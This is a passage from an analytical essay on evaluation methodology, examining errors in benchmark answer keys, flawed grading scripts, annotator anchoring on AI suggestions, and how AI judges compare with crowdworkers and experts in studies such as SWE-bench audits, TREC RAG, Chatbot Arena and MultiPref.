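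### Wrong reference answers

Even specialists write faulty answer keys. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations and their solutions from experts in theoretical physics. GPT-6 first appeared to fail several problems, but when the researchers consulted the experts, they found that all but one of these apparent failures came from subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected their solutions, GPT-6's final score was 49 out of 50.

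Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger audit in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* Physicists reviewed 250 questions from four physics tests, all the questions on which the original grading had rejected every answer from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The model was wrong on 12. The question or its reference answer was faulty in 143 cases, and the grading program had rejected a correct answer in the other 95.

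One of those questions asks for the tension in a rope around three balls that support a fourth, each of weight P. The model answered P/(3√6) and the key had √6P/18. Both equal about 0.136P, but the grading program compared how the formulas were written and gave the model zero. We would expect key errors to be concentrated in these 250 questions, so they don't show how common such errors are in the tests as a whole.

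### Tests that reject good code or pass bad code

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems. A model changes the code, and the change counts as correct if it passes the problem's tests. Three software developers reviewed each problem to remove the unfair ones, but many of these remained.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. In one case the tests load a function called "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention. A correct fix that doesn't use that name fails before the tests check its behavior.

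The 59.4% comes to 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500 even if all the unaudited problems are sound. *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark by the research group Epoch AI, gives an earlier and lower estimate of 5–10%. OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found serious flaws in about 30% of that test's 731 public tasks.

Tests can also be too lenient. *SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written change to Django, a popular tool for building websites, that fixed the reported bug but broke the handling of ordinary lists. The grading script checked only the test for the reported bug and gave the change full marks.

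Their alternative to the script is an AI judge that reads the code, runs it and compares it with the official fix. Human annotators decided 371 cases in which this judge and the script disagreed:

| Task | Disagreements | AI judge right | Script right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fixing the code** | 93 | 88 | 2 | 3 |
| **Writing tests** | 173 | 173 | 0 | 0 |
| **Setting up the software** | 105 | 105 | 0 | 0 |
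| **Total** | 371 | 366 | 2 | 3 |

The annotators sided with the judge in 98.6% of its disputes with the script, but that figure is probably too high. Before deciding, they saw the judge's score and reasoning and another analysis written by a language model, but only a verdict and a log from the script. In the fact-checking study described earlier, people who saw an AI assistant's reasoning did worse than unaided people when the assistant was wrong, and something similar could have happened here. A second researcher rechecked 48 of the project's annotations blind and found one mistake, which is somewhat reassuring.

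Many of the script's errors also took little skill to spot. In one set-up task, all 108 tests passed, but the script couldn't parse the results and recorded a zero. Other disagreements were about partial credit. For an incomplete fix to a spreadsheet library, the script gave 0 and the judge gave 0.25, and it isn't obvious that 0 was wrong. The 366 to 2 result is good evidence that this script was unreliable, but weaker evidence that the judge could tell good code from bad when the tests work properly.

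### The right answer for the wrong reason

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. A grader whose key contains only the final answer will mark the pupil's work correct. Chandra and colleagues graded only final answers, and JudgeBench's labels also depend on whether the final result is correct.

Multiple-choice questions make lucky answers fairly common. Suppose a model solves half of a set of ten-option questions and guesses on the rest. It gets 50% right by solving and 5% by luck, so one in eleven of its correct responses is a lucky guess. If a preference pair includes a lucky guess and a response that reasons well but makes a mistake in the last line, an expert might prefer the second. That preference would count as an error under the answer key, but whether it is one depends on what the user needs. The lucky guess is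 better for someone who only wants the answer, but not for a student trying to learn the method.

The answer key can also be wrong for code. Guan and colleagues describe an AI agent that had to write a test for a bug. A good test fails on the faulty program and passes on the repaired one, and the agent's test did both. But it failed on the faulty program only because it tried to load a function that the repair had added, so it would have failed on any earlier version, with or without the bug. The scoring script gave the test full marks, but the AI judge noticed the problem.

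### When people decided between GPT-6 and JEV

Li and colleagues checked whether errors in the answer key could explain GPT-6's lead over JEV, the cheap judge that returns only probabilities. They took 990 items from three tests, including all 350 JudgeBench pairs, and selected the 163 on which one or both judges disagreed with the original label, plus 20 on which both agreed with it.

A member of the research team then decided all 183 items without seeing the labels or the judges' verdicts. This annotator could use reference works, calculators and code, but not language models. For a pair of responses, the annotator could also answer that both were acceptable, that neither was, or that it was impossible to tell. Li and colleagues counted all three answers as undecided.

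GPT-6 and JEV disagreed on 69 JudgeBench pairs:

| | People chose GPT-6's verdict | People chose JEV's verdict | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original label favoured GPT-6** (60 pairs) | 56 | 0 | 4 |
| **Original label favoured JEV** (9 pairs) | 1 | 1 | 7 |

GPT-6 led JEV by (60 − 9)/350 = 14.6 percentage points under the original labels. Its lead was (57 − 1)/350 = 16.0 points under the human decisions, with undecided pairs counting for neither judge. The lead grew mainly because most of the pairs originally credited to JEV had no clear winner.

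On the 24 JudgeBench pairs where GPT-6 disagreed with the answer key, people confirmed the key on 5, sided with GPT-6 on 2, and couldn't decide on the other 17.

The plan was for two people to review every item, but a language model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, did the second review instead. Where Claude agreed with the annotator, the annotator's decision stood without review by a second person. They disagreed on 39 of the 183 items, and one of the paper's authors made the final decision on those.

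This could have biased the result toward GPT-6 if Claude tends to make the same mistakes as GPT-6. If the annotator wrongly sided with GPT-6 on a pair, Claude would probably agree and the mistake would stand. If the annotator wrongly sided with JEV, Claude would probably disagree and the author could correct the mistake. A second person might also miss some of the first annotator's mistakes, but there is less reason to expect the missed ones to favour GPT-6.

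The tilt can't plausibly explain the whole lead, because the original labels, made without Claude, already favoured GPT-6 by 60 to 9. It does make the increase from 14.6 to 16.0 hard to rely on, since that is a difference of only five pairs. The author who settled the 39 items also knew the overall results so far, but not the judges' verdicts on particular items.

### What a 5% error rate does to the scores

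Suppose a test has 1,000 pairs of responses, and the answer key marks the wrong response as better in 50 of them. A perfect judge disagrees with the key on those 50 and scores 95%. A judge can score higher only by choosing the wrong response in some of those 50 pairs.

Suppose one strong judge, Judge A, is right on 980 pairs, and all 20 of its errors are on pairs the key gets right. Another, Judge B, is right on only 960, but 30 of its 40 errors are also in the key.

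| | Perfect judge | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pairs judged correctly** | 1,000 | 980 | 960 |
| **Errors shared with the key** | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **Pairs on which the judge matches the key** | 950 | 930 | 970 |
| **Measured accuracy** | 95% | 93% | 97% |

Judge B is 2 points less accurate than Judge A but appears 4 points better. It even beats the perfect judge.

The general formula is short. Let a be the judge's true accuracy, e the share of pairs on which the key is wrong, and w the share on which the judge and the key are both wrong. The judge matches a correct key on a − (e − w) of the pairs and a wrong key on w of them, so:

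measured accuracy = a − e + 2w

For Judge B this gives 96% − 5% + 6% = 97%. If its errors had been independent of the key's, w would have been 4% × 5% = 0.2%, and its score would have been 91.4%. Judge A's would have been 93.2% on the same assumption. Random errors in the key therefore shrink the gap slightly, from 2 points to 1.8, but don't change the order. The order reverses only if the key's errors match one judge's errors more often than the other's.

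Errors in an answer key may favour the AI judge or the human annotators if the key comes from a similar source. GPT-4 wrote the original MT-Bench references, so their mistakes would tend to favour GPT-4 as a judge. Human raters produced the key for Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, so a misconception common among people would favour the human labels. A model may also have seen the key in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench problems that the company's reviewers had thought almost impossible. In one problem, the tests required an option that the description didn't ask for, and the model used its knowledge of the project's release notes in its reasoning.

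Li and colleagues found that correcting the labels reversed the order of two judges on HaluEval, a test in which a judge compares an answer with supplied evidence. On 240 answers, JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 scored 86.7% by the original labels. After human reviewers replaced 28 labels, JEV scored 95.8% and GPT-6 scored 98.3%. Both judges had disagreed with 24 of the replaced labels, so correcting those raised both scores by 10 points. The order changed because JEV had matched the other four replaced labels and GPT-6 had matched none of them. The new order is uncertain because the judges disagreed on only ten answers. The reviewers sided with GPT-6 on eight of those, and ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 11% of the time.

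Correcting a key can introduce bias if the reviewers check only the pairs one judge appears to have got wrong. With Judge B, they would find the 20 pairs on which it was right and the key wrong, and raise its score from 97% to 99%, but they would miss the 30 errors it shares with the key. Ansari and colleagues' audit has this weakness, because on the four tests they looked for faulty questions only among those GPT-5.6-Sol had failed. On one of the tests, PHYBench, the corrections moved that model from last of three to first, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 90.2% to 89.9%. Better grading explains much of the rise, but such a small lead could easily come from how the researchers chose the questions.

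The problem is smaller for Chandra and colleagues, who also rechecked the key where GPT-6 seemed to have failed. Their answers were mostly numbers that are hard to guess, so a model would rarely give the same wrong answer as the key. A preference pair has only two choices, so when the key and the judge are both wrong, they always pick the same response.

Reviewing every item that either judge appears to have got wrong, as Li and colleagues did, catches far more of the key's errors. In the example it would catch all 50, because Judge A disagrees with the key on each of them. It would still miss wrong labels that both judges matched, so the 20 extra items were useful. The final human decision confirmed the label on 18 and left the other 2 unresolved. That is encouraging, but with only 20 items, as many as 14% of the labels that both judges matched could still be wrong.

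## What happens when disputed labels get a second look?

Most preference pairs have no answer key, so a team can settle a dispute by asking the original labeller to reconsider or by asking someone new. The verdict may depend on whether that person sees the AI judge's choice and reasoning before deciding.

### When labellers see the judge's reasons

Whenever a labeller's vote on MT-Bench differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed that labeller GPT-4's written judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. The labeller could call the judgment reasonable but keep their vote, call it reasonable and change their vote, or call it wrong.

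In one case, the user asked for four headlines about a bio-energy discovery. The headlines had to be catchy and accurate, and to deal carefully with the ethical dilemmas. GPT-4 pointed out that one assistant's headlines never mentioned ethics. A labeller who had overlooked that part of the request would have had a good reason to change their label.

Labellers called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of disputes and were willing to change their vote in 34%. In the remaining 41%, they found the judgment reasonable but kept their choice. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's judgments may help people judge better. That may be true, but neither figure measures how often GPT-4 was right.

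A labeller can find GPT-4's judgment reasonable without agreeing with it, just as someone who prefers a warm birthday toast can see the case for a teasing one. If we count the labellers' final choices instead, they sided with GPT-4 in only 34% of the disputes and with their own original votes in 66%. The 34% could be too low, because the labellers were reviewing their own votes and people can be slow to admit a mistake.

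The 34% figure could also be too high. GPT-4 writes fluent explanations even when it is wrong, as it was on the question about counting integers, and an unsure labeller may defer to a confident correction without checking it. Some people also change their minds without seeing any argument. In the earlier study where people judged the same pairs twice, their preference changed in 32% of comparisons. That study used different pairs, and the choice often came down to taste, but the similar rate makes it unclear how much of the 34% is due to GPT-4's reasoning.

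A control group would have made the 34% switch rate easier to interpret. Nobody who agreed with GPT-4 saw an argument against its choice, and nobody reconsidered a vote without seeing an argument. If 30% of labellers would switch after reading any well-written case against their vote, most of the 34% would be due to persuasive writing and would be very little evidence of who was right. Researchers could test this by also showing labellers who agreed with GPT-4 an equally polished argument for the other response. If far fewer of them switched, that would be some evidence that GPT-4's reasons were better.

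Showing everyone both sides might work even better. In the experiment with unread stories, people were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from only one AI system.

A newer study, *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), used a similar second look for a different kind of label, whether a chatbot reply expressed social bias. Three of the paper's authors first labeled 125 replies without seeing the AI judge's labels, and their majority vote matched the judge on 79% of them. Each annotator then went back to the replies on which they had differed from the judge, read its label and reasons, and decided whether its label was acceptable. Agreement rose to 97%, which means about 22 of the 26 disputes were settled in the judge's favor.

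Hida and colleagues warn against treating the 97% as independent agreement. Many of these labels are debatable, so an annotator could accept the judge's label without thinking their own was wrong. The procedure also couldn't have lowered agreement, because annotators reconsidered only the labels that differed from the judge's. Agreement would have risen even if an annotator had switched from a correct label to the judge's incorrect one.

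### How far a suggestion can pull people

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers read 200 quotes from conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination, and mark which of 20 themes each quote contained. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. A control group worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 without any reasons.

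Unaided crowdworkers chose only 40% of the themes that GPT-4 suggested, while those who saw the suggestions chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the website displayed them. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. People who saw the suggestions still paid attention. They spent more time on each quote than the unaided group, partly because they had an extra question to answer, and failed about as many of the hidden comprehension checks.

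GPT-4 looked much better when scored against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The researchers used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses themes or adds ones that don't belong. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels made with its suggestions. When another group saw suggestions from Llama 3.1 instead, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

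There was no answer key, so we can't rule out that the suggestions improved the labels by helping people notice themes they would otherwise have missed. But the suggestions could also change the study's conclusions about the community. Only 4 quotes counted as describing a data-based vaccine decision when people worked unaided, compared with 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. A team with only the second set of labels couldn't tell how much the model had changed the count.

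The pull may also affect later comparisons between judges. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models treat international conflicts, used labels from annotators who had seen an earlier judge's assessment. The paper warns that agreement with such labels is inflated for judges that resemble the earlier one. The labels that annotators had corrected should show the least influence, and GLM-4.7 agreed with those more than Claude did (weighted kappas of 0.38 and 0.33). This small gap fits the warning.

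### A fresh look at citations

The US standards agency NIST supports the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests for search systems. One of the 2024 tests covered systems that answer questions and cite web pages. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judgments with GPT-4o's on whether the cited passages backed up the answers, across 45 submissions and 36 topics.

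This was a judgment about citation support, not a preference. The judge read one sentence and one passage and decided whether the passage supported the sentence fully, partially or not at all. Everything needed was on the screen, and this kind of question has a right answer more often than the question of which of two pieces of advice is better.

For 22 topics, people judged from scratch, and their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time. For the other 14, people saw GPT-4o's label and could change it, and agreement was 72%. Some of the increase may have come from easier topics, since the two sets differed. The mix of labels doesn't explain it, because kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rises from about 0.33 to 0.57.

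The researchers then took 537 items on which the person and GPT-4o had disagreed, about 15 per topic. An independent person and a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, each judged all of them from scratch.

| | First person judged from scratch | First person edited GPT-4o's label |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent person matched GPT-4o** | 51% | 52% |
| **Independent person matched the first person** | 31% | 37% |
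| **Independent person matched neither** | 18% | 11% |
| **Kappa, independent person:** with GPT-4o / first person | 0.29 / −0.03 | 0.27 / 0.07 |
| **Kappa, Llama:** with GPT-4o / first person | 0.60 / −0.20 | 0.46 / −0.06 |

With three possible labels, both sides of a dispute can be wrong, so we change the earlier formula for the accuracy gap to the disagreement rate times the difference between the two shares. If the independent person was always right, GPT-4o was more accurate than the first person by 0.44 × (0.51 − 0.31), or about 9 percentage points, on the topics judged from scratch.

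The right-hand column covers cases where the first person saw GPT-4o's label and overruled it. The independent person agreed with GPT-4o's original label in 52% of those cases and with the first person's label in 37%. Judged by the independent person's labels, the edits made GPT-4o's labels worse more often than better and lowered their accuracy by about 4 points overall.

That standard is only one person's opinion, and the two annotators and GPT-4o seem to have applied different thresholds for support. On the disputed items, the first annotator chose "no support" 47% of the time, GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half the time, and the independent annotator chose "full support" half the time. A lenient independent annotator will tend to side with the more lenient of the other two, which was usually GPT-4o. Some of these disputes may therefore have been about how strict to be.

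Others were plain mistakes. One sentence said that the singers Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave both their ages as 19, yet the first annotator marked the passage as giving no support. Thakur and colleagues found that annotators often missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage, and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o made different errors. It confused police with security specialists, overlooked the ends of sentences, and labeled passages as partial support when they shared only a theme with the sentence.

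Llama's agreement with GPT-4o adds little evidence that GPT-4o's labels are right. Both models chose "partial support" for about half the disputed items, so they may share a bias toward the middle label. The independent person's judgments are better evidence, because a person is less likely to share GPT-4o's biases.

### Finding errors in old labels

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2025), Nahum, Calderon and colleagues used blind relabelling to look for mistakes in existing datasets. They took 160 items from each of four datasets that record whether a text is consistent with a source. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 each judged every item with four versions of the prompt, and the researchers averaged the models' probabilities for each answer.

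Two of the paper's authors then relabelled every item where the models disagreed with the original label. They worked separately, with the items in random order, and didn't see the original label or the models' answer. They discussed the items they had labelled differently.

In one item, the source named Hillary Clinton as the Democratic Party's presidential nominee in 2016, and the text said "She is the nominee in 2016." The original label was "inconsistent." The models rated the text consistent with 98% confidence, and the relabellers agreed.

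The paper reports rates of disagreement and of label errors, from which we can work out the models' share of disputes:

| Dataset | Disputed items, out of 160 | Models right | Models' share of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MNBM**, summaries | 63 | 27 | 43% |
| **BEGIN**, dialogue | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| **VitaminC**, fact-checking | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| **PAWS**, paraphrases | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| **All four** | 182 | 84 | 46% |

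The models found 84 wrong labels, or 13% of the 640 items, which is a lot for datasets that researchers use to test other systems. But the original labels were right in the other 98 disputes. The models were therefore about 2 percentage points less accurate than the original labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

The models were right much more often when they were confident. Above 95% confidence, they were right in over two thirds of disputes. About two fifths of the disputes were in that range, so the models must have been right in only about a third of the rest. Replacing every disputed label with the models' answer would have made the data slightly worse. Replacing only those above 95% would have corrected roughly 49 labels and made 24 wrong, a gain of about 4 points. Nahum and colleagues also found that flipping training labels the models confidently rejected improved the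 systems trained on them, while flipping the same number at random didn't.

A judge's confidence isn't always this useful. GPT-5.4 was very confident when it looked for false statements in long chatbot responses, but it did little better than guessing. It had no evidence to check those responses against, whereas GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had the source.

The relabellers also found these items hard. They agreed on 76% of the labels before discussion and 93% after. Most changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one relabeller had spotted a problem the other had missed. A single fresh annotator would have missed some of these problems, which is another reason for caution about the TREC result.

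It also matters who takes the second look, because sending the disputes to the crowdworkers tested here would have settled very little. The researchers asked workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk to label 100 items from each dataset, with three people per item, and rejected nearly half of the submitted work as careless or inadequate. The answers they kept still had a kappa of only 0.07. Of the texts that all three workers called consistent, 38% were labeled inconsistent in both the original and the corrected data.

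These results concerned consistency with a source, which is narrower than overall quality. To test something closer to a preference, Nahum and colleagues used SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries that crowdworkers and experts had already graded from 1 to 5 for relevance, coherence, consistency and fluency. When the grades from GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash differed from the crowd's by more than one point, the experts' grades were closer to the models' more often than to the crowd's, even when the models weren't very confident. The experts had graded the summaries years earlier, so the models can't have influenced them.

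### Choosing between conflicting human evaluations

Sometimes two whole sets of human labels disagree. ReproNLP is a project in which research teams repeat published human evaluations as exactly as they can. In three cases, one repeat closely matched the original and another contradicted it. *Using LLM Judgements for Sanity Checking Results and Reproducibility of Human Evaluations* (Huidrom and Belz, 2025) examines whether AI judges could show which repeat to trust.

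Language models received the same instructions and texts that people had seen, and their scores were averaged in twelve combinations of models. Each system's average score was then compared with the scores from the human evaluations. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| What people evaluated | Models' correlation with the repeat that matched the original | Models' correlation with the other repeat |
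|---|---|---|
| **Explanations of fact-checks:** coverage | 0.87 to 0.98 | −0.66 to 0.01 |
| **Meeting summaries:** informativeness | 0.94 to 0.98 | −0.15 to 0.06 |
| **Basketball reports:** coherence | 0.98 to 0.99 | −0.63 to −0.55 |
| **Basketball reports:** repetition | 0.90 to 0.94 | −0.62 to −0.48 |
| **Basketball reports:** grammar | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.13 to 0.36 |

Every combination of models agreed more with the repeat human evaluation that matched the original. Huidrom and Belz conclude that AI judges can serve as a sanity check when different models agree strongly with each other and with one of two human evaluations, but disagree strongly with the other.

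The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each uses very few systems. The fact-checking evaluation had three, and with that few, two unrelated sets of normally distributed scores would correlate above 0.87 about one time in six. The meeting evaluation had seven, but one was a set of human-written summaries that nearly everyone rated far above the rest. Without those summaries, the models' correlations with the matching repeat fall to between 0.54 and 0.84. They still favour the same repeat, but less decisively.

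In all three cases, two of the three human evaluations agreed, so a majority vote would have reached the same verdict without any models. A harder test would be a case where the original evaluation and one repeat made the same mistake and the other repeat was right. If the models had learned the same mistake from human writing, their verdict would probably have been wrong too.

The models may be better at catching clerical errors. Huidrom and Belz suspect that code used in the meeting evaluation may have attached scores to the wrong summaries, which would explain correlations so close to zero. In the basketball evaluation, one repeat gave its best scores to a simple template system that the others ranked last, so someone may have reversed the signs. Nobody has confirmed either explanation, but an AI judge doesn't need to be very accurate to notice a reversed ranking. Deciding a single disputed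 pair is harder, and these averages don't show how often the models would get one right.

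## When experts relabel the pairs, do they side with the crowd or the judge?

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used experts to check votes by visitors to their site of the same name. They randomly sampled votes on GPT-4-Turbo against Llama-2-13B, a small open model, and on GPT-4-Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts, two Berkeley graduate students, labelled the same pairs of answers blind. They had to check the facts against outside sources such as a search engine, and typically spent three to five minutes on each pair. GPT-4 also judged the pairs.

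| Opponent and expert | Voters matched expert | GPT-4 matched expert | GPT-4's lead | Judge's share of disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-2-13B:** Expert 1 | 72.8% | 81.0% | 8.2 points | 67% |
| **Llama-2-13B:** Expert 2 | 77.8% | 78.5% | 0.7 points | 51% |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo:** Expert 1 | 73.8% | 76.3% | 2.5 points | 55% |
| **GPT-3.5 Turbo:** Expert 2 | 83.1% | 79.3% | −3.8 points | 42% |

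I calculated the last two columns. GPT-4 matched the voters on 75.6% of pairs in both samples, so they disagreed on 24.4%. If we treat an expert's labels as correct, then by the identity derived earlier, GPT-4's lead in accuracy over the voters is 24.4% × (2s − 1), where s is the share of disputed pairs on which the expert sided with GPT-4. For Expert 1 and Llama, 8.2 = 24.4 × (2s − 1), which gives s = 67%.

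On average, GPT-4 led by about 2 points and won 54% of the disputes, which is a very small lead for samples of this size. Each pairing had 160 pairs and about 39 disputes, so the standard error of each share is 8 points. Even the 67%, the most favourable of the four results, is only 26 disputes out of 39, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about 5% of the time.

Chiang and colleagues don't make clear whether they sampled 160 pairs for each pairing or 160 in total. A sample of 160 per pairing is more likely, because no whole number of matches out of 80 or fewer pairs gives a rate of 72.8%. With only 80 per pairing, the standard error would be 11 points.

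They also don't say how they counted ties, which Arena allows. GPT-4's lead is the difference between two agreement rates, so it stands either way. The shares are exact only if there were no ties. If there were, an expert could have sided with neither the voter nor GPT-4 in some disputes, and both shares would be lower.

### Where both experts agreed

One expert's opinion is a shaky standard, and the two experts matched each other on 89.8% of the Llama pairs and 79.4% of the GPT-3.5 pairs. It would be better to score the voters and GPT-4 only where the experts agreed. Chiang and colleagues don't report this, but we can work it out from their table if there were no ties. With two options, three labellers either all agree, or exactly one pair of them agrees. The three pairwise agreement rates therefore add up to 1 plus twice the share on which all three agree:

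share on which all three agree = (sum of the three agreement rates − 1) / 2

On the Llama pairs, the voters and both experts all agreed (0.728 + 0.778 + 0.898 − 1)/2 = 70.2% of the time. The two experts agreed with each other on 89.8% of pairs, so the voters matched them on 70.2/89.8 = 78% of those, and GPT-4 matched them on 83%. On the GPT-3.5 pairs, the voters matched the experts on 86% and GPT-4 on 85%. The difference is about 7 pairs out of 160 in the Llama sample and about 1 pair in the GPT-3.5 sample.

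In both pairings, one chatbot was preferred most of the time, which raises all the agreement rates. The experts preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 82.5% to 89.4% of pairs, so always choosing it would have matched each expert more often than the voters or GPT-4 did. The voters and Expert 1 agreed on 72.8% of the pairs comparing GPT-4-Turbo with Llama, slightly below the 75% or so expected by chance, given how often each chose GPT-4-Turbo. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranges from −0.07 to 0.42 between the voters and the experts, and from 0.23 to 0.31 between GPT-4 and the experts. These figures again assume no ties. GPT-4's agreement with the experts varied less, but neither GPT-4 nor the voters were good at identifying the pairs in which the weaker chatbot gave the better answer.

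Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between voter–expert and expert–expert agreement to voters making mistakes and overlooking factual errors. This explanation is plausible for the Llama pairs, where the gap was 12 points for one expert and 17 for the other. On the GPT-3.5 pairs there was hardly a gap, since Expert 2 agreed with the voters more often than with Expert 1.

The results show no sign that GPT-4, as the judge, favoured answers from GPT-4-Turbo, a model in its own family. It chose them in about 79% of pairs in both samples, less often than either expert did.

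### Crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that AI judges agree more with crowdworkers than with experts. It used MultiPref, one of the datasets on which Omar and colleagues tested whether models could replace annotators. MultiPref is unusual because two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of its 10,461 pairs. The labels came from 227 people and cover 5,323 prompts (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*).

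With only two labels per pool, a split leaves no majority, and the result depends heavily on how the researcher resolves it. Depending on which rule Jha applied, the experts and the crowd named opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of pairs. The main analysis therefore uses only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and the crowd named opposite winners on 9.2% of these, or about 265 pairs. On another 14.4%, one pool named a winner and the other called a tie.

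Ordinary noise could produce the 9.2% even if the experts are no better than the crowd. Suppose every labeller in both pools independently picks the better response 82% of the time, and nobody calls a tie. Two labellers who agree with each other are then right about 95% of the time. Two experts who agree and two crowdworkers who agree would therefore name opposite winners on about 9% of response pairs.

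Jha's second dataset supports the same conclusion. It consists of MT-Bench votes, some from the benchmark's authors and others from recruited experts. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. Two groups that both count as expert contradicted each other about as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did. Splitting a single pool into two groups and measuring how often they contradict each other would be a good control, but MultiPref has too few labels per pair for that.

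Switching pools did not change the ranking of the six chatbots in MultiPref. Jha warns against reading much into this, because the chatbots' win rates typically moved by about 2 points and one neighbouring pair was only 0.8 points apart. Jha estimates that if ten chatbots were spread over the same range, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing places.

Three AI judges then labelled a sample of 2,500 pairs in both orders. The table covers the pairs on which each judge stuck to its verdict:

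| Judge | Matched experts | Matched crowd | Lean towards crowd (95% interval) | Reversed its verdict when the order changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3.6-35B-A3B** | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points (3.4 to 10.3) | 44.6% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points (2.2 to 8.2) | 24.5% |
| **Gemma-4-26B-A4B** | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points (0.8 to 6.7) | 23.7% |

These rates are much lower than those in the Arena audit, partly because ties count and partly because MultiPref's chatbots were more evenly matched.

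A judge that leans towards the crowd may still be at least as accurate as the crowd. To work out which side the experts would take when a crowdworker and a judge disagree, we also need to know how often the crowd matched the experts on the same pairs. Jha gives that rate for the whole dataset but not for the stratified sample that the judges saw, so we can't calculate how often the experts sided with the judge in these disputes, although we can for Arena.

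### Why GPT-4 leaned one way and the newer judges the other

We can compare the two studies by how often the AI judge agreed with the expert when a crowd annotator and an expert disagreed. On the Arena pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the expert in 51% to 61% of these disputes, calculated from the same identity with the roles exchanged. Jha's judges sometimes matched neither group's label, but when they matched one, it was the experts' label 42% to 46% of the time.

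The observed gap may be partly due to chance. Each Arena percentage comes from only 27 to 44 disputes and has a standard error of 8 to 10 points, so a judge that agreed with the expert 45% of the time in the long run could easily have agreed 55% of the time in one of these samples. Chance is less likely to push all four percentages above 50%, though they are not independent.

The difference may also come from who the crowd was. Arena's voters had written the prompts themselves, while at most one of the four people who labelled a MultiPref pair could have done so. When an Arena voter and a graduate student disagreed, the voter may have known something about the request that the student didn't. GPT-4 had no access to the voter's intentions either, so it and the student could have agreed for that reason and both been wrong about what the user wanted.

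The two studies also used different kinds of experts. Chiang and colleagues used graduate students, who labelled everything in the sample, from poetry to programming. MultiPref used people screened for expertise in a domain. If specialists notice problems that both crowdworkers and mid-sized models miss, a judge's choices will look closer to the crowd's. Graduate students working outside their field would have less of that advantage.

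The experts had a search engine and instructions to check facts, which should have helped them catch false claims that voters had missed. GPT-4 may have known some of those facts. Jha doesn't say how thoroughly MultiPref's experts checked facts, so we can't tell whether the lean towards the crowd would remain if they had all checked thoroughly.

The strength of the judge probably matters, but the evidence is weak. Jha's three judges are open models of modest size, and two of them use only about 3 or 4 billion of their parameters at a time. The more often a judge reversed its verdicts, the more it leaned towards the crowd. If that pattern held for much stronger judges, they might not lean at all, or might lean towards the experts. But three judges would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and the two steadiest had almost the same reversal rate.

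Jha first suspected that noise in the labels weakened the measured lean. If so, the steadier judges should have shown a stronger lean, but they showed a weaker one, so Jha withdrew the explanation. The judges may instead have learned crowdworkers' tastes from their training data, since developers often buy preference labels from paid crowds. Jha had no records of that data and couldn't test this.

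Ties could make the judges agree less with experts than with crowdworkers even if both groups have the same taste. If a split between two experts counts as a tie, and experts split more often than crowdworkers do, the experts' combined label will be a tie more often. A judge that nearly always names a winner would then match the experts less often. The cleanest check would compare the judges with each group only on the pairs where both groups were unanimous, but Jha doesn't report that comparison.

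The judges' instability is a bigger worry, because it is large compared with a lean of 4 to 7 points. When Jha included the pairs on which the judges had contradicted themselves, the lean shrank to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three results were compatible with no lean. Changing only the answer format, from a structured record to a single digit, made one judge contradict itself on more than half of 500 pairs. Almost all of the changes from one winner to the other went in the same direction.

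In a first run with Qwen3.6-27B on half as many pairs, Jha found a lean of 3.2 points, which was not clearly different from zero. The lean became clear only after Jha doubled the sample. Jha discloses this, but enlarging a sample after a disappointing result raises the chance of a false positive.

### Votes from people who ran the code

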